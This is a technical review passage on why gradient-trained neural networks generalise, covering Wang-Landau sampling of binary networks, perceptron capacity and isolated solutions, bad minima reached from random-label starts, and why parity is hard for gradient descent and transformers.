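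Good solutions also existed in the narrowest networks. When Peleg and Hein trained such networks on 400 images, the networks fitted every image and generalised well. The resulting weights also fit any small subset of those images, but SGD did not find similar weights when it trained on only the subset.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The Wang-Landau algorithm, developed by physicists, can sample outcomes far too rare to find by guess and check. Among all arrangements of 100 coins, only one shows 100 heads, while about 10^29 show exactly 50. Random tosses would practically never produce 100 heads. But a random walk through the arrangements would spend equal time at every head count from 0 to 100 if it were made less likely to enter each count in proportion to how common that count is. The algorithm estimates the necessary correction during the walk, and the correction gives the number of arrangements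 with each head count.

Pakman and colleagues applied the algorithm to networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly.

1. Start with any network, set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and set a correction factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine in these experiments) and calculate the new scores A′ and Q′.
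3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)). The walk always accepts a move to a pair that currently seems rarer, and often refuses a move to one that seems more common.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f and add one to the count of visits to that pair. Pairs with many networks receive more visits at first, so their estimates grow and the walk enters them less readily.
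5. When all pairs have had roughly the same number of visits, reset the counts and replace f by its square root. Repeat from step 2 with these smaller corrections, and stop once ln f has fallen from 1 to 2^-17.

The estimates give the distribution of test accuracy among all networks that make no training errors. This distribution falls so quickly away from its peak that guess and check would almost certainly return a network with test accuracy near the peak.

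To save time, Pakman and colleagues divided the scores into overlapping ranges, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. They limited the search to networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a ten-point band around the peak. The longest run still took 645 hours, almost 27 days.

### Results that favour sampled networks

Before this study, physicists had used the method on networks with ordinary real-valued weights. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, trained networks on 40 points to tell apart two interleaved spirals. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. At the same training loss, sampled networks averaged 83 to 87 percent test accuracy, while networks trained with Adam averaged 71 to 78 percent.

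*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to four tasks, using a variant based on molecular dynamics. It treats the weights like the positions of atoms and uses the slope of the loss to move them, which is more efficient than changing them at random. Sampled networks with low training loss generally did better than networks trained by SGD and similar methods. The researchers call this a high-entropy advantage, where entropy means the logarithm of volume. According to the version published in 2026, the advantage is larger in narrower networks. In one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

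The advantage can be especially large on tasks that show grokking, where a network memorises its training data first and generalises only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* attributes the delay to optimisers that lower the loss too quickly and get stuck at solutions that don't generalise, much as a liquid that cools too fast becomes glass. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks on arithmetic with remainders after they had also memorised new, noisy data. Sampled networks kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75 percent.

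These results contradict Peleg and Hein's, since sampled networks do better than trained ones. The condition for accepting a network may be part of the reason. Zhang and Yang compared networks with a similarly low training loss, whereas guess and check accepts any network that makes no training errors. Zhang also kept the sampled weights within a narrow range and mentions no such limit for Adam. If weights can't grow, a low loss requires every training point to be far from the decision boundary, which excludes many of the networks that guess and check would accept. Without a limit, Adam can lower the loss by making the weights larger instead.

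### More data, smaller gap

Pakman and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that gradient descent may matter most when data are scarce. They note that Peleg and Hein had at most 32 examples, and they describe the experiments by Yang and colleagues as using much more data. Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among ten classes, from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. Their base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862. For the trained networks, they used a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights, with either all the data at every step (GD) or small batches (SGD).

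With the base network and 30 MNIST images, the sampled networks reached 28.5 percent accuracy and the networks trained by gradient descent reached 58.7 percent. With 600 images, they reached 75.0 and 88.5 percent. The table shows the trained networks' lead in percentage points for every case.

| Data and network | GD, 30 images | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
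| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

All twelve gaps shrank between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight shrank and four grew. Three grew by about one point or less, well within the spread of the training results. The fourth, for gradient descent with the deeper network on MNIST, grew by 4.3 points. At 600 images, trained networks were still between 5.4 and 13.5 points ahead. Gradient descent did better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in 16 of 18 comparisons, so the trained networks' advantage does not come from the noise of small batches.

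Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more training images depends on how one measures it. For the base network on MNIST, the sampled networks improved on guessing, which gives 10 percent accuracy with ten classes, by 38 percent as much as gradient descent did at 30 images and 83 percent as much at 600. This supports Pakman and colleagues. But a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100 percent. The sampled networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

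A smaller gap also doesn't mean that trained networks are more typical. Pakman and colleagues found that the distribution of test accuracy among networks that fit the training data became narrower as the training set grew. A trained network five percentage points above the peak of a narrow distribution can be rarer than one ten points above the peak of a wide distribution.

It is also unclear whether the amount of data explains the earlier disagreement. The experiments by Yang and colleagues include a spiral with 40 training points, hardly more than Peleg and Hein's 32 images, and 250 images from MNIST. Forty points may cover a two-dimensional spiral much better than 32 images cover handwritten digits. But Pakman and colleagues used 300 MNIST images, about as many as Yang and colleagues, and their sampled networks were 6.5 to 16.6 points behind. The studies also differ in network size, since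 one of the networks Yang and colleagues used had only 362 weights.

Pakman and colleagues trained on at most 1 percent of MNIST. If the gap kept shrinking, it might vanish with much more data, but nobody has tested this by direct sampling. They also point out that networks with binary weights differ from those in ordinary use.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Kerekes and colleagues traced the preference for low rank in matrix factorisation to training dynamics. Matrix factorisation is simple enough for proofs, and Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* whether guess and check would also find low-rank tables.

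They proved that in the limit of infinite width, guess and check does no better on the unmeasured part of the table than a single draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights and width k, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. In a two-layer network, each entry of the table is a sum over the hidden units of one random weight multiplied by another. Two entries in the same row share the first weights but have different second ones, whose signs are random, so the entries are uncorrelated. As the number of hidden units grows, the entries approach a joint Gaussian distribution, in which uncorrelated numbers are independent. In the limit, the known entries therefore contain no information about the others.

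Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had earlier proved that gradient descent from a small random start succeeds on a two-layer linear version of the task. Together, the two theorems establish what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first case in which gradient descent is provably better than guess and check.

Adding layers has the opposite effect. A product of many random square matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others, so it is close to a table of rank one. So if the true table has rank one, most random products that fit the measurements are close to it. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of a bad result falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. The proof covers only linear networks and requires rescaling the weights to keep the size of the product fixed.

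Experiments agreed with both theorems. For five-by-five tables of rank one with 15 measurements, guess and check got worse as width increased, until it was no better than chance, and improved as depth increased to ten layers. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh units. With leaky ReLU (a version of ReLU that shrinks negative totals instead of setting them to zero), guess and check showed the same trends, but gradient descent did worse in the width experiment.

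The width theorem does not contradict the results of Mingard and colleagues for wide networks. In the theorem, each column of the table is the network's output for a separate input, and these inputs have nothing in common. Images of digits overlap, so a wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar images, and the training labels contain information about the test images. The theorem also requires an activation function that is symmetric around zero, such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. Finally, it keeps the limit on the training loss fixed as the width grows. At any given width, a stricter limit might still lead guess and check to good solutions.

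### Basin volume as data grow

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, tested the version of the hypothesis in which training tends to end in large regions. They trained networks on different amounts of data, then estimated the volume of the basin around each one from random directions, as in the earlier studies of poisoned networks. They defined each basin by the loss on a small training set that all the networks fitted, usually with a cutoff of 0.1.

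On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained only on the small set had the largest basins but much lower test accuracy than networks trained on more data. This is expected if training favours large basins, but it contradicts the idea that the largest basins generalise best. It may also explain why SGD fails to find the good solutions that Peleg and Hein knew existed for small training sets.

Adding data changed the order of basin sizes. Nearly all basins shrank, but those of networks trained on little data shrank faster, so the basins of better networks became relatively large. Networks trained on extra, wrongly labelled examples nearly always had smaller basins than normally trained networks, as in earlier studies. Fan and colleagues conclude that a small training set allows many sharp solutions that generalise badly and a few that generalise very well.

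The pattern did not always hold on a spiral data set or on arithmetic with remainders, where training sometimes ended in smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins may together take up more volume than a few large ones. Guess and check depends on this total volume, so measuring single basins cannot show what a typical fitting network is like. The estimates also leave out any part of a basin that straight lines miss, although Fan and colleagues think the differences they found are larger than the resulting errors.

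### What remains in conflict

The studies disagree most plainly about how the size of the network affects the generalisation of sampled networks.

| Study | Task | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Zhang | Spirals, 40 examples | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes of images, up to 600 examples | Slightly better in five of six cases | Better in three cases, worse in three |
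| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse, down to chance | Better |

These differences probably have several causes, because the studies differ in task, type of weights, amount of data and the condition for accepting a network. On images, the direct comparisons with properly initialised training favour gradient descent, but they cover at most 600 examples. The Gaussian-process comparison covers 10,000 examples and shows almost no difference, but it relies on an approximation and a stricter condition.

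An experiment could separate these causes by using one ordinary network with real-valued weights, the same images throughout, and training sets from about 30 to 10,000 examples. At each size, it would compare networks trained by SGD from a standard initialisation with two groups of sampled networks: one required only to make no training errors, and one also required to match the SGD networks' margins. The sampling would need a method such as the one Yang and colleagues used, because guess and check is infeasible beyond a few dozen examples.

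If the gap in test error closed for the group that only had to fit the training data, the architecture and the data would be enough to explain generalisation at that size. If it closed only for the group with matching margins, gradient descent would contribute by finding solutions with large margins. A gap that remained in both groups, even with 10,000 examples, would mean that gradient descent also selects for something else.

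## Are the networks found typical? Models that can be solved exactly

Sampling experiments on images can only estimate how far trained networks differ from typical ones. For a single unit, called a perceptron, mathematicians can calculate how many weight settings fit random data, how far apart those settings lie, and which ones certain algorithms find. Below, a pattern is an input of N random numbers and the answer the unit must give, and the density is the number of patterns per weight.

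### Cover's count

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways a perceptron can label P points in N dimensions. If the unit has no bias term and any N of the points are linearly independent, the number is

L(P, N) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} C(P−1, k)

where C(P−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from P − 1. For 10 points in 3 dimensions, this gives 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible labellings. For 4 points in 3 dimensions it gives 14, the number of functions that a unit with two binary inputs and a bias can compute.

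The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Every labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if the boundary can pass through the new point without changing the old labels. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so L(P, N − 1) labellings allow both labels. Therefore L(P + 1, N) = L(P, N) + L(P, N − 1).

The share of labellings of P points that a perceptron with N weights can produce equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 coin tosses. This share is exactly one half when P = 2N, and for large N it drops abruptly around that point. With 1,000 weights, a perceptron can produce about 99 percent of the labellings of 1,900 points, but only about 1.5 percent of the labellings of 2,100. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, summarise Cover's result by saying that N weights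 can store about 2N random patterns. Better training can't raise this limit, because no setting of the weights produces the remaining labellings.

### Gardner's volume

Cover's count shows whether any weights fit a set of patterns. In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner calculated what share of weight space fits. Each pattern rules out half of all weights, and the average share left by P patterns, taken over all sets of patterns, is 2^−P. This never reaches zero, but a few unusually easy sets dominate the average. Gardner therefore averaged the logarithm of the share, which describes a typical set. She used the replica method, a technique from physics that isn't rigorous. As patterns accumulate, the weights that fit point in increasingly similar directions. For a typical set, the share reaches zero at a density of two patterns per weight, called the capacity, in agreement with Cover.

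The capacity is lower if each weight can only be 1 or −1. There are then 2^N settings, and on average 2^(N−P) of them fit P patterns, so the capacity can't exceed 1. The average is misleading here too, because with 1,000 weights and 900 patterns it is about 10^30, yet almost no set of 900 patterns has a solution, meaning a setting that fits them all. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard used the replica method to predict a capacity of about 0.833. Each answer is one bit, so a binary perceptron can store at most about 0.83 bits of random answers per one-bit weight.

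Mathematicians have proved that the predicted capacity is correct for continuous weights, even when each weighted sum must exceed zero by some margin. Huang (2024) explains in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* that these proofs use convexity. Any mixture of two solutions, scaled to the right length, is also a solution. This argument fails for binary weights because a mixture of two binary settings usually isn't binary.

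The binary result took much longer. Ding and Sun showed in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that solutions exist up to 0.833, and Huang showed that none exist above it. Both proofs assumed that a certain function has its maximum where numerical calculations suggest. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) gives a computer-assisted proof of these assumptions. In *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (2026), Jo and Lee accept that proof and give the capacity as 0.8330786.

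### Why most binary solutions are isolated

Two binary settings are one flip apart if they differ in the sign of a single weight. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a solution k-isolated if no other solution lies within k flips, and strongly isolated if k is a fixed share of the number of weights. Physicists predicted that almost all solutions are strongly isolated at every density above zero, even when solutions are extremely plentiful.

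The first proofs covered a symmetric version of the perceptron, which Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová introduced in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019). In this version, each weighted sum must lie within κ√N of zero, rather than have a particular sign. Perkins and Xu proved the prediction for this version in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (2021), subject to an assumption about the shape of one function. Abbe, Li and Sly proved it by a different method.

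A numerical example shows how the isolation arises. With a million weights, 500,000 patterns and κ = 1, a random setting satisfies each pattern with probability 0.683, so Perkins and Xu's formula gives about 2^1,000,000 × 0.683^500,000 solutions, or roughly 10^218,000. Flipping one weight in a solution changes every weighted sum slightly, which pushes about 283 of them past their limit on average. The chance that a flip pushes none past its limit is about e^−283, or 10^−123. There are a million weights to flip, so at most about one solution in 10^117 has another solution one flip away.

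Flipping more weights at once doesn't at first make reaching another solution more likely. Flipping k weights breaks roughly √k times as many patterns, and for small k the chance of breaking none shrinks faster than the number of ways to choose k weights grows. In this example, the two balance at about 1,400 flips, so a typical solution has no other solution within that distance. This is only 0.14 percent of the weights, but it means that no path of smaller steps leads from one typical solution to another. The effect appears only in large networks. With 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, by the same calculation, up to 12 percent of solutions could have another solution one flip away.

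Perkins and Xu justified this kind of calculation with a planted model, in which one first chooses a solution and then draws patterns it satisfies. The method works if the number of solutions is usually close to its average, which is false for the original perceptron. Gong and Li avoided this problem by making the number of patterns random, which makes different kinds of constraint independent. They proved strong isolation for both versions at every density where solutions exist.

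### Rare clusters

Simple algorithms find solutions, even though the solutions' isolation suggests that they should be very hard to find. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015). Their calculations, also not rigorous, indicated that a few extremely dense regions of solutions exist among the isolated ones, and that simple learning rules end up in them.

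Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved a version of this for low densities. They define a cluster as all the solutions that can be reached from a given one by single flips, passing only through other solutions. The symmetric version has a cluster so wide that it contains two solutions with opposite signs for every weight. This cluster is exponentially rare, meaning its share of all solutions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−cN) for some constant c above zero. The original version has a cluster almost as wide, and Gong and Li's theorem implies that it also holds a vanishing share of the solutions.

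Abbe and colleagues also gave a fast algorithm that finds solutions in this cluster. For the original perceptron, it first sets most of the weights arbitrarily. It then finds the patterns whose weighted sums are furthest from the required value and sets the next block of weights by majority vote among them. Later rounds repeat this step with fewer patterns and smaller blocks. The running time grows as the square of the number of weights.

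Solutions in wide clusters tend to satisfy the limit with a margin. Abbe and colleagues proved that almost all solutions that also satisfy a stricter limit belong to clusters whose width is a fixed share of N. In the numerical example, one flip typically changes a sum by about 0.002√N, so a solution that satisfies κ = 0.9 can undergo many flips before it violates κ = 1. Only about one solution in 10^16,800 satisfies the stricter limit, but that still leaves about 10^201,000 of them, which is why an algorithm can find one even though a random draw from the solutions never would.

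### Why algorithms miss the isolated solutions

A local search flips weights to reduce the number of errors. In the example, a setting one flip away from a typical solution still gets about 283 patterns wrong. Far more settings with equally few errors are far from any solution, so the error count barely indicates whether the search is close to one.

Gong and colleagues proved a more general result for stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the data change slightly. Suppose such an algorithm finds an isolated solution, and the data then change by a tiny random amount. It can find an isolated solution again only if the new problem has exactly one solution near the old one. They showed that the probability of this can't approach 1. A stable algorithm can therefore find isolated solutions at most about 84 percent of the time, and a stable algorithm that almost always finds some solution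 almost never finds an isolated one. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) concerns algorithms that fix the weights one at a time.

The limit of 84 percent is probably much too high, and Gong and colleagues leave open whether the real figure is zero. The restriction to stable algorithms also matters. Gong and Li mention random XORSAT, a logic problem whose solutions can be just as frozen, but which ordinary elimination of variables solves easily. Nobody has shown that every fast algorithm must avoid isolated perceptron solutions.

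### Where algorithms fail

The density at which fast algorithms stop working is also unknown. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2024) raised the density at which an algorithm provably succeeds from 0.005 to 0.1. Its method first finds weights between −1 and 1 that satisfy the constraints, then gradually rounds them. Jo and Lee went further with an online algorithm, which chooses each weight after seeing the corresponding number in every pattern and can't revise it later. They calculated how far such choices can push the weighted sums on average, which gives the exact density at which online algorithms begin to fail.

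| Density | Original binary perceptron with zero margin |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's majority algorithm provably succeeds below this density |
| 0.1 | Li and colleagues' algorithm provably succeeds up to this density |
| 0.327 to 0.367 | Jo and Lee's threshold for online algorithms lies in this range |
| About 0.74 | Belief propagation, which passes messages between weights and patterns, seems to succeed up to this density in simulations |
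| 0.833 | Solutions cease to exist |

The gap between 0.74 and 0.833 could reflect a real barrier or a lack of better algorithms. For the symmetric version, *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) shows that an overlap gap rules out stable algorithms at some densities where solutions exist. An overlap gap means that no group of solutions has certain intermediate distances between its members. As the data change gradually, a stable algorithm's outputs would have to pass through those distances. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025) reaches a similar limit for all fast algorithms, assuming that certain well-studied lattice problems are hard. Abbe and colleagues ask whether algorithms fail at the density where the wide cluster disappears, and the question remains open.

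### Other weights and hidden layers

*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports the same combination of isolated solutions and rare, accessible regions when each weight can take more than two values. Baldassi and colleagues say their results also extend to deeper networks, but the proofs described above cover only single units.

When weights are continuous, a solution can't be an isolated point if every weighted sum is strictly on the right side of zero, because a small enough change in the weights leaves all the answers the same. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) compares discrete and continuous weights, counting solutions in the discrete case and measuring their volume in the continuous one. For a perceptron with continuous weights and zero margin, the set of solutions is convex, so it forms one connected region.

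Trained networks can still be atypical within such a region. Suppose there are 1,000 patterns at right angles to one another and far more weights than patterns. About 92 percent of the weight settings that fit a given pattern do so with a margin of at least a tenth of the weighted sum's standard deviation. Of the settings that fit all 1,000 patterns, only 0.92^1000, or about one in 10^36, have that margin on every pattern. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the largest possible margin, which here exceeds one standard deviation. Random sampling would practically never produce such a solution, even though this problem has no isolated solutions for training to avoid.

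### Counting errors on real images

Random patterns lack the structure of real data. To study the effect of that structure, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, used the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate how many binary weight settings produce each number of training errors.

With random inputs labelled by another perceptron, the counts followed a bell curve centred on 50 percent errors. With handwritten zeros and ones, they fell almost linearly on either side of the centre. Adding a hidden layer kept this general shape. If one digit was more common than the other, the peak moved away from 50 percent, which didn't happen with random inputs. This shift would be expected if most settings give nearly all the images the same answer, because the error rate then depends on how common each digit is. It also fits the bias towards such functions that Mingard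 and colleagues proved for random perceptrons.

Mele and colleagues used artificial data to vary the difficulty, drawing 60 points from two clouds in 41 dimensions with centres on opposite sides of the origin. When the clouds overlapped, most settings got about half of the points wrong. When the clouds were far apart, the counts peaked at the lowest and highest error rates, so most settings separated the clouds and about half of those labelled them the right way round. Wrong labels in the data moved the peaks back towards the centre. So settings that fit the data can be common if the data are simple enough. But these counts don't show whether the settings are isolated, how well they generalise or which of them training finds.

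### How much carries over to real networks

There are two reasons not to apply the perceptron results directly to trained networks. First, the answers are random, so there is no pattern to generalise from, and the results concern only how easily solutions can be found. Second, binary weights make solutions look more isolated than they would in a ReLU network, where continuously rescaling the weights connects equivalent settings.

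Generalisation can be measured if another perceptron supplies the answers. Abbe and colleagues note that if several solutions remain, generalisation depends on which one the algorithm finds. According to Baldassi and colleagues, solutions in the dense regions generalise better than typical ones. This resembles Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD does better than guess and check on small sets of images, although here the advantage comes from the kind of region an algorithm can reach, not from gradients as such.

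In these models, nevertheless, the solutions an algorithm finds can provably be wholly atypical of those that fit the training data. In the binary perceptron, they are atypical as functions as well as in their weights, because any two different weight settings disagree on some inputs. There is therefore no general law that successful search must resemble random sampling. The result is compatible with the weaker volume hypothesis of Scherlis and Belrose, that training favours large regions, because the wide cluster is far larger than any isolated solution. The cluster is still atypical because the isolated solutions are so numerous that together they make up nearly all solutions.

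## Which networks training cannot reach, and which it only rarely reaches

Ordinary training very rarely ends at a network that fits its training data but fails on new examples. The four views describe only what the usual training recipes do from a random start, so they don't rule out training that ends at such networks. With a different start or different data, SGD can end at networks that those recipes almost never produce. Some other functions are even harder to learn by gradient training, although small networks can compute them, and researchers have proved why for some of these functions.

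### Starting from memorised noise

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, led SGD to badly generalising networks in two stages.

1. They made several copies of each training image, set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero, and gave each copy a random label. They then trained a randomly initialised network until it fitted the copies.
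2. They kept the resulting weights and trained the network on the original images with their true labels.

The first stage uses no true labels, so the researchers didn't need to know where the bad solutions were. The second stage uses the ordinary loss, whereas the training of poisoned networks rewards wrong answers.

With plain SGD, ResNet18 made no training errors on CIFAR-10 from either start, but its test accuracy was 84.8 percent from a random start and 56.0 percent from the start fitted to random labels. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell by as much as 40 percentage points. Liu and colleagues then added three common training techniques: a penalty on large weights, data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) and momentum. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

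| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Weight penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each addition alone undid most of the damage, and any two together undid nearly all of it. Momentum may have worked by enlarging the steps. At the usual strength of 0.9, it makes movement in a steady direction about ten times as fast, and Liu and colleagues mention that an unusually large step size might also help plain SGD recover from a bad start.

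Plain SGD hardly moved in the second stage. The distance between the starting and final weights was 0.21 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. With all three additions it was 12.4 times, mostly because the weights shrank. A vector that ends 12.4 of its own lengths from where it began must have started at least 11.4 times as long, so shrinking alone could account for nearly all the distance. Liu and colleagues instead take the figure as a sign that the additions change the landscape around the bad start.

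The experiment shows that plain SGD's bias toward simple functions can be too weak to undo a bad start, so random starts are part of the reason training finds simple functions. But the earlier test by Teney and colleagues showed that a complicated start doesn't always do lasting harm.

### Reaching chosen weights by adding data

Another question is whether adding the right data could make training end at a chosen set of weights. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call the weights reachable if some added data would make the average gradient over the combined data set zero there. Gradient descent would then stay at those weights if it arrived there.

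The original data pull the weights away from the target, and the added data have to pull back equally hard. In least-squares regression, a single example can pull with any strength, so an arbitrarily small share of added data can be enough. In classification with the usual losses, each example can pull only so hard in the direction that matters, so the amount of added data must exceed a threshold, which rises with the strength of the original pull. For the badly performing neural networks that Lu and colleagues chose as targets, the threshold ranged from about 1 to about 2.5 times the number of original examples.

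For neural networks, exceeding the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. A zero gradient at the target also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the target from a given starting point, or that the target is stable at a given step size.

Training cannot settle at a given setting of the weights if no data set makes the gradient zero there. For example, in a two-weight network that multiplies its input by uv, weight decay steadily shrinks the difference between u² and v², so training can never settle at u = 4, v = 0.5, whatever the data. It can settle at u = v = √2, which computes the same function. In this case, training with weight decay rules out some weight settings but no functions.

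### Why gradients say little about a parity

A parity function takes some of its input bits and outputs whether the number of ones among them is odd. The parity of two bits is "exactly one input is on", which a single unit cannot compute but a network with a hidden layer can. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used a network with 10d hidden ReLU units, which can compute every parity of d bits. They trained it on random inputs to learn the parity of a randomly chosen subset of the bits. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

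Their explanation starts from the fact that there are 2^d subsets and therefore 2^d possible targets. If we write the answers as 1 and −1, any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target and w one of the weights. For half the mean squared error, the gradient with respect to w is

E[p(x) ∂p/∂w] − E[h(x) ∂p/∂w]

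where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the target, and it measures the correlation between the target and one fixed function of the input, ∂p/∂w. The 2^d parities are like perpendicular axes in a space of 2^d dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of a function's correlations with all of them add up to the function's mean square. The average squared correlation is therefore only 1/2^d of that mean square. Adding up over all the weights gives

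Var ≤ G² / 2^d

Here Var measures how much the gradient varies from one target to another, and G² is an upper limit on the mean squared length of the vector of derivatives ∂p/∂w.

With 30 bits, 2^d is about 1.07 billion, so the signal, meaning the part of the gradient that depends on the target, is typically at most G/32,768. Estimating the gradient from a batch of m examples adds noise of up to about G/√m. A batch could need about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs, to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. With 50 bits, the signal is typically at most about 3 × 10^-8 times G, and rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic could hide it even with unlimited data. The bound holds for every architecture, so making the network wider or deeper doesn't remove the problem.

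Other methods find the subset easily. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that each example gives a linear equation for the subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset with a probability above 99.9 percent. The difficulty affects statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages over many examples.

It also depends on how many targets are possible. If the subset is known to contain exactly three of the 30 bits, only 4,060 targets are possible, and the limit on the signal rises to about G/64. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that parity is hard for statistical-query algorithms if the number of bits in the subset and the number left out both grow with the length of the input. The parity of all the bits is a single known function, so this argument doesn't imply that a network will fail to learn it.

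### Functions that depend on every bit

Transformers nevertheless have trouble with the parity of all the bits. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this to parity's high sensitivity. A function's sensitivity is the number of single bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For inputs of n bits, parity has a sensitivity of n, while the sensitivity of "most bits are ones" grows only as √n and that of "the first bit is one" is 1.

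In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed weights by hand that make a transformer compute parity, but training didn't find such a solution. They also noticed that a small change to one of their weights greatly increased the loss. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long inputs, all transformers that compute highly sensitive functions are fragile in this way.

An example suggests why. An attention layer takes a weighted average over the positions in its input. If it weights 1,000 bits equally, flipping one of them changes the average by only 0.001, so later layers must magnify this difference about a thousandfold to change the answer. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a layer's values by their spread, so a spread of 0.001 multiplies them by 1,000. But if a slight change in the network's weights raises the spread to 0.01, the magnification falls to 100 and the network no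 longer responds properly to single bits. Such solutions therefore occupy very little of weight space, and the loss rises very steeply around them.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured sharpness, which is how much small random changes to the weights affected the outputs. Sharpness increased with input length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower for the less sensitive functions and hardly increased. In 39 successful runs on parity with 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. So training can find parity at this length, but Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that didn't converge. Their theorem also helps explain why solutions for short inputs fail on longer ones, since even a tiny deviation from the exact solution matters once the input is long enough.

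The same preference affects what transformers infer from incomplete data. Hahn and Rofin created random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on between 128 and 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The functions the transformers learned were less sensitive than the true ones. Hahn and Rofin then fitted new transformers to every input, and those that learned the less sensitive functions ended at flatter minima. The theory covers only the limit of very long inputs and transformers in which each position can attend to all the others, and it describes the loss landscape, not the path of training.

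Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove a stronger result about volume. Once the input is long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs for which no single bit flip changes the answer. Parity has no such inputs, so the set of weights that compute it at all lengths has zero volume. They conclude that functions like parity are "provably unlearnable".

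That conclusion is too strong for inputs of ordinary length. By the same criterion, "the first bit is one" also has zero volume, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer, yet Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which transformers learned it well. Suppose attention gives the first position 1,000 times as much weight as any other. The first position then receives half of the total weight when the input has 1,001 positions, but about 1 percent when it has 100,000. Fixed weights can therefore work well over a wide range of lengths and still fail on longer inputs. Gradient descent can also get as close as one likes to a set of solutions with zero volume, such as the curve uv = 2, which has zero area.

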